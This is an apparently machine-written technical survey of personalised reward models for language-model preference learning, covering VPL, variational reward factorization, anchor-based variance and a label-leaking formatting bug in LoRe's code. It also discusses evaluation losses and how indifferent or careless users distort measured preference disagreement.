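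Eldagla and colleagues found that the per-user terms did not reliably improve accuracy on real data (see the next section). Even so, the split makes the default explicit, so a developer can see how far the data have moved a user from it.

None of these models records the uncertainty in its estimates of a user's preferences. A small reward difference can come from many evenly split choices or from a few choices and a strong penalty, and the fitted weights look the same in both cases.

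### Variational preference learning

One solution is to represent the user by a range of possible tastes instead of a single estimate. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) does this with a hidden variable z, a list of numbers that summarises what a person likes. The method, VPL, has three parts.

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, takes several of one user's choices and outputs a bell curve q(z) with a mean and a variance. The curve should be wide when the choices leave the user's tastes unclear.
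2. The reward model draws a value of z from that curve and scores responses with r(x, y, z).
3. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

average log-probability of the user's choices − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The KL term measures how far q(z) is from p(z), a fixed distribution that describes users before they have made any choices. It keeps q(z) close to p(z) unless the choices are informative enough to justify a difference.

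For a user with no data, the developer can draw many values of z from p(z) and get a different reward for each. In the divided town from the first section, about half the draws would strongly favour y and the rest would strongly favour y′. For a user known to be indifferent, q(z) would be narrow and every draw would give almost equal rewards to y and y′. The average prediction is about 50% for both users, but the developer can distinguish them by the spread of the predictions.

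VPL can represent an indifferent user only if some values of z give flat rewards, and it can learn those values only from indifferent people in the training data. In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues used artificial users who valued different qualities, such as helpfulness or honesty, and removed pairs on which the users all agreed or were indecisive. With two such users and the small language model GPT-2, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a single shared reward model. With four users, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. Barreto and colleagues' simpler reward features reached 61.6% in a similar four-quality test. These results show that VPL can identify which of a few clear tastes a user has, but they don't test whether it can recognise a user who has no clear taste.

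The encoder can also fail to use the information it receives. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* cites evidence that VPL suffers from "posterior collapse" when users give little feedback. The curve q(z) then stays the same whatever the user chose, so everyone gets the same predictions. A developer could wrongly conclude that the users are all very uncertain.

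Poddar and colleagues use VPL's uncertainty to choose the questions whose answers should reveal most about z, which are usually ones on which people differ. In simulated robot tasks, this method performed as well with half as many questions. For a low-variance user, these questions are more informative than random ones, because choosing each response equally often is better evidence of indifference when the question divides most people than when the two responses are nearly identical.

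### Putting users' rewards on a common scale

Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z led to rewards of very different sizes. When a user's choices are consistent, the size of the gap between two rewards hardly affects how well the model fits them. A gap of 5 gives the preferred response a probability of 99.3%, and a gap of 50 gives it almost 100%, so training can settle on either.

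This is a problem when one assistant learns from many users' rewards, because the users with the largest numbers dominate. Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to other responses:

scaled reward of y = average over y′ of P(y ≻ y′ | x, z).

The scaled reward always lies between 0 and 1. The next table applies it to three invented users who each rank three responses in the same order, and compares each response with the other two.

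| User | Original rewards | Scaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly indifferent | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.54, 0.50, 0.46 |
| Decisive | 20, 10, 0 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.00 |
| Decisive, with inflated rewards | 200, 100, 0 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.00 |

The scaling removes the arbitrary difference between the two decisive users and keeps the nearly indifferent user's rewards close together. Z-scores would make all three users' rewards identical. Poddar and colleagues found that the scaling improved performance in simulated navigation and object-moving tasks. They did not test its effect on training a language model, but it is safer than z-scores for putting a low-variance user on the same scale as everyone else. Errors in the predicted probabilities still carry over to the scaled rewards, so if the model has overfitted the choices of a user who chose at random, that user's scaled rewards will also be far apart.

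### Variational Reward Factorization

Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) combines VPL's bell curves with LoRe's weighted average of shared reward functions. An encoder turns each of the user's choices into its own bell curve, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and VRF combines them into one curve for the user:

μᵤ = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²), σᵤ² = 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²).

Choices that the encoder treats as more informative count for more, and σᵤ shrinks with every additional choice. Each shared reward function also has a bell curve, and the user's weight on a function is larger when its curve is closer to the user's in both mean and spread.

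The combination formula can understate the uncertainty about users with weak preferences. The means don't appear in the formula for σᵤ², so contradictory choices reduce the uncertainty as much as choices that agree. For example, if two choices both have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the combined curve has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. If the means are 1 and −1 instead, the combined mean is 0, but the variance is still 0.5. That variance is reasonable if the user really is in the middle, but two contradictory choices are little evidence of that.

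In the examples from PRISM, σᵤ was 0.75 for a user with three consistent choices and 0.56 for one with ten choices spread over five styles. The VRF paper interprets σᵤ as reflecting both scarce data and varied tastes. A developer who sees a high value therefore can't tell whether to collect more data or accept that the user likes different things at different times.

VRF also changes the loss. Let Δₖ be the reward difference between two responses according to shared function k. The predicted probability that the user prefers the first response is

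P = σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)), where m = ΣwₖΔₖ and s² = Σwₖ(Δₖ − m)².

Here m is the user's reward difference, as in LoRe, and s² measures how much the shared functions disagree about this pair. For the earlier user, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on functions that favour opposite responses by 3 points, m is 2.4 and s² is 3.24. The prediction is 92% in LoRe and 83% in VRF. If all the weight is on one function, s² is zero and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A large s² also reduces the pair's effect on training.

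The weights must still add up to one, so VRF represents an indifferent user in the same way as LoRe. With these two functions, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which give m = 0 and s² = 9. Even if the user had made a thousand evenly split choices, the model would assign them the highest possible uncertainty for the pair and learn less from their data. A flat shared function would avoid this by giving m = 0 and s² = 0. The variance s² therefore measures mixed tastes and doesn't show how much evidence there is about a user.

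The paper compares VRF with other methods on artificial users from the PersonalLLM dataset, where each user's taste is a mixture of ten reward models, and on real users from PRISM. The table gives the average of two accuracies, one for users in the training data and one for new users.

| Model | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 90.4% | 60.1% |
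| VPL | 86.6% | 59.2% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 60.0% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 60.8% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 61.8% |

On real people's preferences, VRF is 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the shared model, while VPL and LoRe are no more accurate. VRF's gain depends on the new loss, without which its accuracy on PRISM falls to 58.2%. A small number of choices can badly mislead a personalised model. PReF was 94.4% accurate for PersonalLLM users in the training data, but 81.1% for new users with nine comparisons each, well below the shared model's 90.5%.

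For weak preferences, the accuracy of the predicted probabilities matters more than how often the model picks the right winner. The paper measures this accuracy with the log-likelihood loss that Raj also used. Predicting 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693. On PRISM, the shared model scored 0.686 and VRF 0.635, so the shared model's probabilities were barely more useful than a constant 50%. On TL;DR, a dataset of judgements about summaries, with 100 training comparisons per known user, the shared model scored 0.757, worse than the constant, and VRF scored 0.686.

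Part of this gain may come from making predictions less confident. A developer could make the shared model less confident too by dividing all its reward differences by one constant, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The tests on PRISM used only the highest- and lowest-scored responses from each interaction and recorded only which one scored higher, so VRF couldn't learn how large the score gaps were.

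### Why two anchors identify a mean and a variance

Some reward models store a variance for the response instead of the user. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models in which opinions of a response follow a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s. The mean shows how much people like the response on average, and s shows how much they disagree about it. The probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is then

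P = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

Comparisons alone can't determine r and s. As in the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same number to every mean leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. So does multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number. For example, if two responses have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, people choose the better one 76% of the time. The percentage is the same if the means are 2 and 0 and the standard deviations are 2.

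Fang and colleagues solve this with anchors, which are fixed thresholds of quality. For each response, two labels record whether it reaches a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂, roughly dividing responses into bad, normal and good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the response reaches each one, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂) be the corresponding points on a standard bell curve. Then

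r − τ₁ = s × z₁ and r − τ₂ = s × z₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes r and leaves

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂), and then r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of opinions place a response above 0 and 50% place it above 1, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and r = 1. If the shares for a second response are 69% and 50%, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0, so s = 2 and r is still 1. People like the two responses equally on average, but their opinions of the second are spread twice as widely.

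Two anchors are necessary because the known distance between them fixes the unit of measurement. A single anchor fixes only a reference point, so multiplying every mean's distance from that point and every standard deviation by the same factor would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

The training loss adds the error in predicting the anchor labels to the error in predicting preferences, with a weight chosen by the developer. Fang and colleagues report better results than with other reward models on four datasets. Existing datasets rarely contain anchor labels, so the researchers generated them by splitting the scores from another reward model or a language-model judge at two percentiles. Each response gets one score, so these labels don't directly show how much people disagree about it. That information has to come mainly from the shares of annotators who chose each response.

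Here s describes a response, not a user, but a developer could apply the same reasoning to one person. Suppose two users each choose the better of two responses 76% of the time. For the first, quality changes their liking by 0.2 points per unit and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. For the second, both numbers are 1. Comparisons alone can't tell these users apart. Suppose each also says whether a middling response is "acceptable" (above −1) and whether it is "excellent" (above 1). The first user almost always calls it acceptable but not excellent. The second calls it acceptable 84% of the time and excellent 16% of the time.

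The two labels therefore distinguish a user with weak, steady preferences from one with strong, erratic ones only if both users mean the same thing by "acceptable" and "excellent". A user who reserves "excellent" for one response in a thousand will call nearly everything "acceptable", even if they strongly prefer some responses to others. Users can thus still use the scale narrowly when it has only three words. Anchors help most when the developer can tie them to something concrete, such as whether the user would send the drafted email without changing it.

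### No preference, or no evidence

The following example shows the benefit of storing both an estimate of a user's preference and its uncertainty. Suppose the average user's reward is 1 point higher for short replies than for long ones, with a standard deviation of 1 across users. Ines has made 100 choices between short and long replies, Jonas has made none and Kai has made four. The model combines each person's choices with the population distribution. The last column gives the chance that the person has a clear preference, defined as a reward difference of more than 1 point in either direction. Someone with a clear preference would choose one kind of reply at least 73% of the time.

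| User | Choices, short to long | Estimated reward difference | SD of the estimate | Predicted probability of choosing short | Chance of a clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 50 to 50 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 51% | under 0.1% |
| Kai | 2 to 2 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 61% | 26% |
| Jonas | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 70% | 52% |

Ines's choices show no preference about length, and the model's estimate for her has very little uncertainty. She might still be choosing carelessly, which only the tests described earlier could reveal. The model assigns Jonas the average preference, but with so much uncertainty that he could easily be indifferent. Kai's choices are as evenly split as Ines's, but the model's prediction for him is closer to its prediction for Jonas.

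A model that stored only the estimates could still distinguish Ines from Jonas in this population, but not in an evenly divided one. Suppose the average reward difference is 0 and the standard deviation is 2, because many people strongly prefer short replies and about as many strongly prefer long ones. The estimate is then 0 for both Ines and Jonas, so the model predicts that each has a 50% chance of choosing the short reply. But the standard deviation is still 0.20 for Ines and is 2 for Jonas, so Jonas has a 62% chance of having a clear preference. If the developer learned exactly what Jonas likes, the assistant could give him the reply he would choose about 78% of the time instead of 50%. Learning exactly what Ines likes would raise her figure to only about 54%.

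## Checking whether the per-user part improves prediction

Adding a per-user term almost always improves a model's fit to its training data, because the model has more numbers to adjust. The term is useful only if it also improves predictions of choices the model hasn't seen. A developer should check this before using a fitted term to conclude that a user is indifferent, since the term may be mostly noise.

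### Own, population and other-user directions

To check whether the per-user part improves prediction, Eldagla and colleagues predict the same held-out pairs in several ways. In their model, a reward is a direction in the space of response embeddings, and responses further along that direction get higher rewards. The test has three steps.

1. Set aside some of each user's conversation turns. All the pairs from one turn stay together, because the same response appears in several of them.
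2. Use the remaining pairs to fit one direction for the whole population and one for each user.
3. Score each user's held-out pairs with the population's direction, with the user's own, and with that of another user chosen at random.

| Result on held-out pairs | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Own direction beats the population's | Personalisation improves prediction |
| Own direction beats another user's, but not the population's | The ratings contain information about personal taste, but too little to make up for the error in estimating it |
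| Own direction and another user's do equally well | The fitted directions contain no usable information about who the user is |

Comparing a personalised model only with an off-the-shelf reward model would be misleading. On Community Alignment, a preference dataset from about 15,000 people in five countries, the full model of Eldagla and colleagues was 3 percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward model they built on. The gain was just as large after they set every per-user term to zero, so the model had learnt what this population likes but nothing useful about individuals.

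### No gain on two real datasets

For Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues used data from 200 English-language users, each with at least 50 pairs and a median of 225. They fitted models with between 1 and 20 basis directions, five times each. The per-user terms lowered held-out accuracy by 0.07 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.19 percentage points across fits.

The researchers tried nine penalty strengths, including no penalty, in case the penalty was holding the per-user terms too close to zero. The terms made no difference to prediction at any strength. They also didn't help for the 37 users with at least 250 pairs, so a shortage of data is not an obvious explanation either.

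Prediction was no better for new users. The researchers fitted the shared parts of the model to 140 users, froze those parts, and then fitted a per-user term for each of the other 60.

| Pairs from the new user | Population direction only | With a per-user term | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.24 ± 1.29 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
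| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

With five pairs, personalisation lowered accuracy by 1.24 points, though the result varied by about as much between runs. A penalty suited to such small samples would keep a new user close to the population direction when their choices were uninformative, so personalisation would do little harm. The drops in accuracy therefore suggest that the penalty was too weak for five or ten pairs.

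In the own-versus-other comparison, the advantage of a user's own direction was about zero on both Community Alignment and PRISM. Tests of generated text also show little benefit. In the PRISM-X study by Kirk and colleagues, 530 PRISM participants returned two years later and rated a language model fine-tuned on individual preferences only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than one fine-tuned on pooled preferences.

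### Planting preferences to test the method

A result of zero could mean that the data contain no personal preferences or that the method can't find them. Eldagla and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by running the method on data with known preferences.

They created 60 artificial users, each of whom liked some qualities of a response and disliked others. All 60 judged pairs from the same pool of 1,200 responses. This matters because if each user had judged only responses written to suit them, training could have found a single direction that identifies tailored responses in general, and personalisation would have seemed unnecessary. At least two users had opposite preferences on 37% of the distinct pairs.

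| Direction used to predict a user's held-out choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 48% |
| One direction for everyone | 52% |
| Another user's | 58% |
| The user's own, as fitted | 91% |
| The user's true direction | 100% |

These figures come from one split of the data, where the user's own direction had a 33-point advantage over another user's. Across four runs, it averaged 40 points.

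The artificial users made 240 choices each on average, far more than PRISM participants, so the researchers also planted a preference in the PRISM data, using 15 pairs per user. They chose a direction in the embedding space, removed the existing differences between responses along it, and added a difference of known size. Half the users preferred responses further along the direction, and the other half preferred the opposite. Held-out accuracy was 54% with no planted difference and 83% with one. With the planted difference, using each user's own direction gave 88%, and using a single direction for everyone gave 57%. PRISM therefore has enough data per user to reveal a personal preference of this kind.

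### What the result of zero leaves open

The planted preference was very strong. The embeddings contain 4,096 numbers, so a random direction typically accounts for about 1/64 (1/√4,096) of the length of the difference between two responses. The weakest difference that Eldagla and colleagues report planting was half the median length, or about 32 times as large. Their method might therefore miss a preference of ordinary size. They acknowledge that the controls don't rule out preferences that are weaker or that the embeddings represent differently.

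These controls included no indifferent users. For the 60 artificial users, the researchers kept a pair only if the user clearly preferred one response, and in the PRISM control both groups had equally strong preferences. A control for low-variance users would add a group with no preference along the planted direction. If the model works, its predictions for that group should move towards 50%.

An average can also hide gains for a few users. If 2% of users gained 10 percentage points and everyone else's predictions stayed the same, average accuracy would rise by 0.2 percentage points, about as much as it varied between fits. The users who gained might be the ones with unusual tastes, for whom personalisation is most useful.

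Personal preferences may also appear in data other than choices. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to predict choices in a sample of PRISM. The model was right 62.4% of the time with no information about the user. When it had the user's written instructions for an AI and their ratings of what matters in a response, and inferred a description of the user before scoring, accuracy rose to 66.2%.

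Accuracy doesn't measure the strength of a preference, which is its most important limitation for low-variance users. With one basis direction, a per-user term can change the predicted winner only by reversing the population's reward, which happened in 13 of 1,000 cases. In the other 987, accuracy would have been the same even if the term had measured perfectly how much the person cares.

### A formatting fault in LoRe's released code

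When Eldagla and colleagues compared their method with LoRe, they found a fault in LoRe's released code. The code stored the preferred response as ordinary text but the rejected response as a list, so the rejected response reached the language model with square brackets, quotation marks and commas around it. A model could therefore identify the preferred response by its lack of brackets.

The held-out pairs had the same fault, so testing on them did not reveal it. Accuracy was about 98% before the researchers corrected the formatting and about 59% afterwards, no better than the pretrained reward model. The fault also made LoRe's basis functions nearly identical, because each one learnt to detect the brackets. According to the researchers, correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the fault affected the accuracies in the original paper.

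The code had a separate fault in its baseline, which loaded a column of numbers from an internal layer of the pretrained reward model instead of the part that outputs the score. A personalised model would look good compared with this baseline even if personalisation did nothing.

An accuracy of 98% is suspiciously high, because people don't agree with themselves that often. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had participants both rate and rank the same four conversations. Assuming no ties, the agreement between ratings and rankings was equivalent to putting about 79% of pairs in the same order. Single responses may be easier or harder to judge consistently than whole conversations, but a model that predicts 98% of choices between them has probably found a shortcut.

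A developer can look for this kind of leak with a few inexpensive checks.

| Check | Sound code | Code with the formatting fault |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the same text as both the preferred and the rejected response | The rewards are identical | The rewards differ |
| Swap winners and losers at random before formatting the text, then retrain | Accuracy of about 50% | Accuracy stays near 98% |
| Predict each user's choices with another user's reward | Accuracy is no higher than people's tastes overlap | Accuracy stays near 98% |
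| Look only at pairs that the user scored almost equally | Accuracy is usually lower | Accuracy stays near 98% |

The swap has to happen before formatting. Eldagla and colleagues ran a useful control in which they flipped labels at random and retrained, and accuracy fell to about 50%. But flipping labels after the language model has processed the text can't show whether the brackets reveal the original label, because they stay with the original loser and no longer predict the new label.

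### Gains that other studies report on PRISM

PReF, the model that builds each user's reward from shared base rewards, seems to contradict the result of zero. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports that, with fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF outperforms a single shared reward model by 10–15% in AUC-ROC on the paper's PRISM and artificial datasets. AUC-ROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 50%.

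But the preferences that PReF predicts in this test came from language models playing PRISM's participants, rather than the participants themselves. The researchers used this simulation because PReF learns best when many people judge the same pair, whereas PRISM participants wrote their own prompts. It gave them about 50 judgements per prompt.

| | Reward Basis Decomposition, Community Alignment | Reward Basis Decomposition, PRISM | PReF, PRISM |
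|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the judgements | Participants | Participants | Language models playing participants |
| Users | 200 | 1,029 | About 1,500 |
| Data per user | Median of 225 pairs | Median of 15 held-out pairs | Fewer than 10 answers for the reported gain |
| Held-out data | New turns from known users, and new users | New pairs from known users | New users and new prompts |
| Baseline | The same model without per-user terms, and another user's direction | Another user's direction | A separately trained shared model |
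| Gain from personalisation | About zero | About zero | 10–15% in AUC-ROC |

PReF's split is stricter, since both the users and the prompts in its test set are new. Its baseline is also reasonable. The amount of data per user can't explain the difference, because PReF gains from fewer than ten answers while Reward Basis Decomposition gains nothing from hundreds. The most likely explanation is the source of the judgements. A language model that plays a person from a written profile may apply the profile more consistently than the person would, which gives PReF a clearer pattern to fit.

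The two results are therefore compatible. PReF can learn the tastes of simulated users from a few answers, but this doesn't show that it can learn the tastes of the people they imitate. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and four conversations and asked it to rank the conversations. Its rankings agreed with the participant's on about 61% of pairs. If PReF's simulated users match real people no better than GPT-4o did, a model that predicted the simulated users perfectly would agree with the real people on only about 61% of pairs.

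In a further test, 28 volunteers preferred PReF's personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. This is better evidence because real people made the choices. However, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of personalisation from the benefit of adapting to what most volunteers liked. Showing each volunteer some answers personalised for somebody else could have separated the two.

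Gains in predicting the participants' own choices are small. Zhang and colleagues tested a shared Bradley–Terry reward model, which picked the preferred response in 63.3% of PRISM pairs. Three personalised models scored between 56.7% and 58.3%, and SynthesizeMe scored 62.8%. Only their own model, P-GenRM, beat the shared model, at 65.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran something close to an own-versus-other test. When P-GenRM used the preferences of eight similar users instead of the user's own, its accuracy fell to 57.7%. The fall could mean that the user's own history contains useful information about their tastes, but it doesn't measure taste alone. P-GenRM reads the history as text, which can include earlier turns of the same conversation, and another person's history may be about an unrelated topic and mislead the model.

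### Why accuracy is a poor measure for low-variance users

A nearly indifferent user chooses almost at random, so even a model with the user's exact rewards can't predict those choices reliably. The next table gives the best accuracy such a model could reach if the reward differences within pairs are normally distributed around zero.

| SD of the user's reward differences | Best possible accuracy |
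|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 78% |

An accuracy of 52% is therefore as good as possible for the user in the first row but a failure for the user in the last. Having many indifferent users in a dataset lowers every model's average accuracy and shrinks the differences between models.

This doesn't apply to users who have clear preferences but rate on a narrow scale. Their choices are as predictable as anyone's, even though their ratings make every pair look like a near-tie. Grouping results by the spread of users' ratings would help distinguish these cases. If a model predicts the choices of low-variance users well above chance, at least some of them have real preferences. Accuracy near 50% doesn't show that they are indifferent, because the model may have failed to learn what they like.

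Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model correctly predicts indifference. Suppose a user is indifferent between short and long replies. The population model predicts an 88% chance that they will choose the short one, and a personalised model predicts 50%. Both are right half the time, but the log-likelihood loss is 1.13 for the population model and 0.69 for the personalised one.

### Choosing a loss that shows the gain

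Two other common measures also use the predicted probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Expected calibration error groups predictions of similar confidence and measures how far the average prediction in each group is from how often people chose the favoured response. When a well-calibrated model gives the favoured response a 70% chance of being chosen, people choose it about 70% of the time.

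*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports that, on PRISM, variational reward factorization (VRF) reduced the Brier score from 0.240 for the shared model to 0.224 and the calibration error from 0.084 to 0.027. Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.250. But on the larger version of the summary dataset TL;DR, calibration error rose slightly, from 0.116 to 0.122, while the other two measures improved slightly.

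Calibration error can be low even when a model's predictions for individual users are wrong. For example, if half of users are indifferent and the other half choose the popular response 90% of the time, a model that predicts 70% for everybody is perfectly calibrated overall but wrong about every user.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Log-likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
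| 70% for everyone | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% for indifferent users, 90% for the rest | 70% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

Only the last two columns show that the second model distinguishes users who care which response they get from those who don't. A developer should therefore compare models using the log-likelihood loss or the Brier score, and calculate calibration error separately for low-variance users and for everyone else.

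Making all predictions less confident can also lower the loss, without any personalisation. To find the source of a gain, a developer can compare four versions of a model on the same held-out pairs.

| Version | What an improvement over the previous row shows |
|---|---|
| Population reward | – |
| Population reward, with all differences divided by one constant | The original model was too confident, or not confident enough |
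| Population reward, with a separate constant for each user | Some users' choices follow popular taste more closely than others' |
| Full per-user reward | Users differ in which responses they like |

Only the version with a separate constant for each user could identify people with weak preferences, although it still can't distinguish them from people who choose erratically. The developer should estimate each user's constant from training data and shrink it towards the population's constant.

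### What reward models memorise

A model that memorises its training pairs can appear to capture its users' preferences well. In the Community Alignment tests, LoRe predicted 99.5% of training choices but only 61% of held-out ones, while Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5% and 67%. A large gap between training and held-out accuracy suggests that the fitted weights describe particular pairs rather than a person's tastes.

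Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorisation for individual pairs. They trained the same shared reward model on 25 different subsets of PRISM and did the same for Community Alignment. Each pair was in the training data 20 times and out of it 5 times. Their measure is

memorisation = average probability of the correct choice when the pair is in the training data − average probability when it is not.

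If a model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.95 after training on the pair and 0.60 otherwise, memorisation is the difference, 0.35. Each user's pairs were either all used in training or all held out, so the second probability measures how well the model predicts the choices of users it was not trained on.

Verhoeven and colleagues then estimated how much different features of a pair contributed to each probability. In PRISM, the larger the gap between the user's two scores, the better the model did on the pair after training on it. When the pair was not in the training data, the size of the gap made little difference except at the extremes. They call this misallocated memorisation, because an ideal model would learn general rules for obvious cases and memorise only difficult ones.

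Part of this pattern comes from the training objective. For PRISM, the objective included the size of the user's score gap, so a closer fit to pairs with large gaps is expected. But the gap was also a strong predictor in Community Alignment, where the models had no direct access to it.

These findings suggest that low-variance users have little influence on what a shared model learns from PRISM, since their score gaps are small. Near-ties may still be less predictable than other pairs. The estimates describe the effect of the gap after accounting for many other features, such as which language model wrote each response, and large gaps may often coincide with those features.

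Memorisation is also a problem for users with unusual tastes. In PRISM, the most memorised pairs were often ones where the user preferred a very brief response. The models had learnt that people usually like longer responses, so they predicted these choices poorly unless they had trained on them. A user who consistently likes short answers might look erratic under a shared model, although their choices follow a simple rule that a per-user term could capture.

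The models also learnt patterns specific to the datasets. In PRISM, memorisation depended most on which language models had written the two responses, and in Community Alignment, one of the strongest influences was a user characteristic closely tied to a particular round of recruitment. A per-user term could improve prediction by fitting similar patterns, so a developer who finds a gain should check that it holds on test data from different conversations and language models.

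### Results by rating spread

No published study appears to report how much personalisation helps users with a small rating spread compared with other users. The analysis by Verhoeven and colleagues comes closest, but its models are not personalised, and it groups pairs by score gap rather than users by rating spread. A pair with a small gap may come from a user who scores most other pairs far apart.

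Other studies group users in ways that don't isolate spread. VRF was the most accurate model in each of three groups of new PRISM users, divided by how uncertain it was about them. That uncertainty depends on how much data a user has provided and how varied their tastes seem, so an indifferent user with many ratings could fall into any of the groups. Zhang and colleagues grouped users by similar preferences and found that accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across groups. Some of the lower figures may reflect weak preferences, but the grouping doesn't show which.

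Anyone with the PRISM data could make the missing comparison. Each user's spread should come from training ratings in opening turns, because using the test ratings would group users partly by the outcomes that the model has to predict. Near-ties have to stay in the test set, or the users with the smallest spread will disappear from it.

The comparison has to pool users, because 15 held-out pairs are far too few to judge one person. If the true accuracy is 50%, an estimate from 15 independent pairs has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Pooling 15 pairs from each of 200 low-variance users reduces the standard error to 0.9 points, or somewhat more because pairs from the same turn share responses. That would be enough to tell whether accuracy for low-variance users as a group is close to 50% or nearer the 60–65% that reward models usually reach on PRISM.

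## Measuring how much preferences differ across a population

Personalisation can help only where people's preferences differ, so the differences are worth measuring before building a model with per-user terms. Unreliable users can make a population look more divided than it is, while low-variance users can make it look more united, especially if a filter removes their ratings.

### Careless answers can look like disagreement

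Suppose two people have identical preferences, and each mislabels 20% of pairs independently of the other. They disagree whenever exactly one of them makes a mistake, which happens on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs.

A minority of users who answer at random has a similar effect. If a fifth of users answer at random and the rest always agree, two randomly chosen users are both careful, and so agree, with probability 0.8² = 0.64. In the other 36% of cases, at least one is guessing, so they disagree half the time. The overall disagreement rate is 0.36 × 0.5 = 18%, none of which comes from differences in taste.

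Let d be the true rate of disagreement between two users and q the chance that exactly one of them makes a mistake. Users who really agree then appear to disagree with probability q, and users who really disagree appear to do so with probability 1 − q. This gives

observed disagreement = q + d(1 − 2q), so d = (observed disagreement − q) / (1 − 2q).

Mistakes pull the observed rate of disagreement towards 50%. With q = 0.32, a true rate of 30% appears as 43%, and a true rate of 60% appears as 54%. A mostly united population therefore looks more divided than it is, and a sharply divided one looks slightly less divided.

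Showing users the same pair twice gives an estimate of the error rate, q. If everyone has the same error rate, two users with identical tastes disagree with each other as often as one user disagrees with their own earlier answer. For example, if users disagree with one another on 40% of pairs and with themselves on 25% of repeats, their true preferences differ on (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.50) = 30% of pairs.

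This shortcut fails when error rates vary a lot between users. In the population where a fifth of users guess, the average user contradicts themselves on 10% of repeats, and the formula estimates true disagreement at 10% when it is actually zero. A developer can fix this by estimating error rates separately for reliable and unreliable users. The guessers' error rate is 50% and everyone else's is zero, so the average error rate is 10%. That makes q 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, and the corrected disagreement is zero.

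A developer can't tell a divided population from an indifferent one without asking people the same question more than once. In both of the towns from the first section, two randomly chosen residents disagree about half the time. But when asked again, residents of the divided town always repeat their choice, while residents of the indifferent town repeat it only about half the time.

### Narrow scales and filters can hide disagreement

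Ana scored one response 74 and another 66, and Ben gave them the reverse scores, so they disagree about which is better. Their scores for each response are only 8 points apart, so measuring disagreement in points would put them among the most similar users in PRISM. Two people who disagreed in the same way but used scores of 95 and 20 would be 75 points apart on each response.

Removing near-ties can make a population's preferences look more uniform than they are. Suppose 50 people prefer response A and 50 prefer B, but 40 of B's supporters, and none of A's, score the two responses less than 10 points apart. A filter that drops gaps under 10 points leaves 50 votes for A and 10 for B. B's share of the votes falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance that two randomly drawn votes differ falls from 50% to 28%.

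Some studies use much stricter filters. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) tests a method for choosing which response to show a user whose tastes may change. It keeps only PRISM turns with four responses and a score spread above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 30 points on the original slider. This leaves 5,011 of 27,151 turns, or 18.5%. Much of the loss comes from requiring four responses rather than from removing near-ties, because the later turns of a PRISM conversation have only two responses. The 5,011 turns are 63% of the 8,011 opening turns.

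Other filters exaggerate disagreement. Barreto and colleagues dropped examples on which two or fewer of their eight reward models dissented. The models therefore split 5 to 3 or 4 to 4 on every remaining example, so at least 15 of the 28 pairs of models (about 54%) disagree on each one. This suits a test of personalisation, but the high disagreement rate comes from the filter.

### Subtracting the noise

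Many measures of diversity start with one number per user, such as an average score or the share of times the user picked the shorter response. These numbers vary between users partly because each rests on limited data. The correction is

true between-user variance = observed variance − average sampling variance.

The sampling variance is how much a user's number would vary if they gave a new set of ratings. Raj uses the same subtraction to estimate how much slopes differ between raters.

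The next table applies it to four invented populations in which each user makes ten choices between a short and a long response.

| Population | Observed variance of users' shares | Average sampling variance | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
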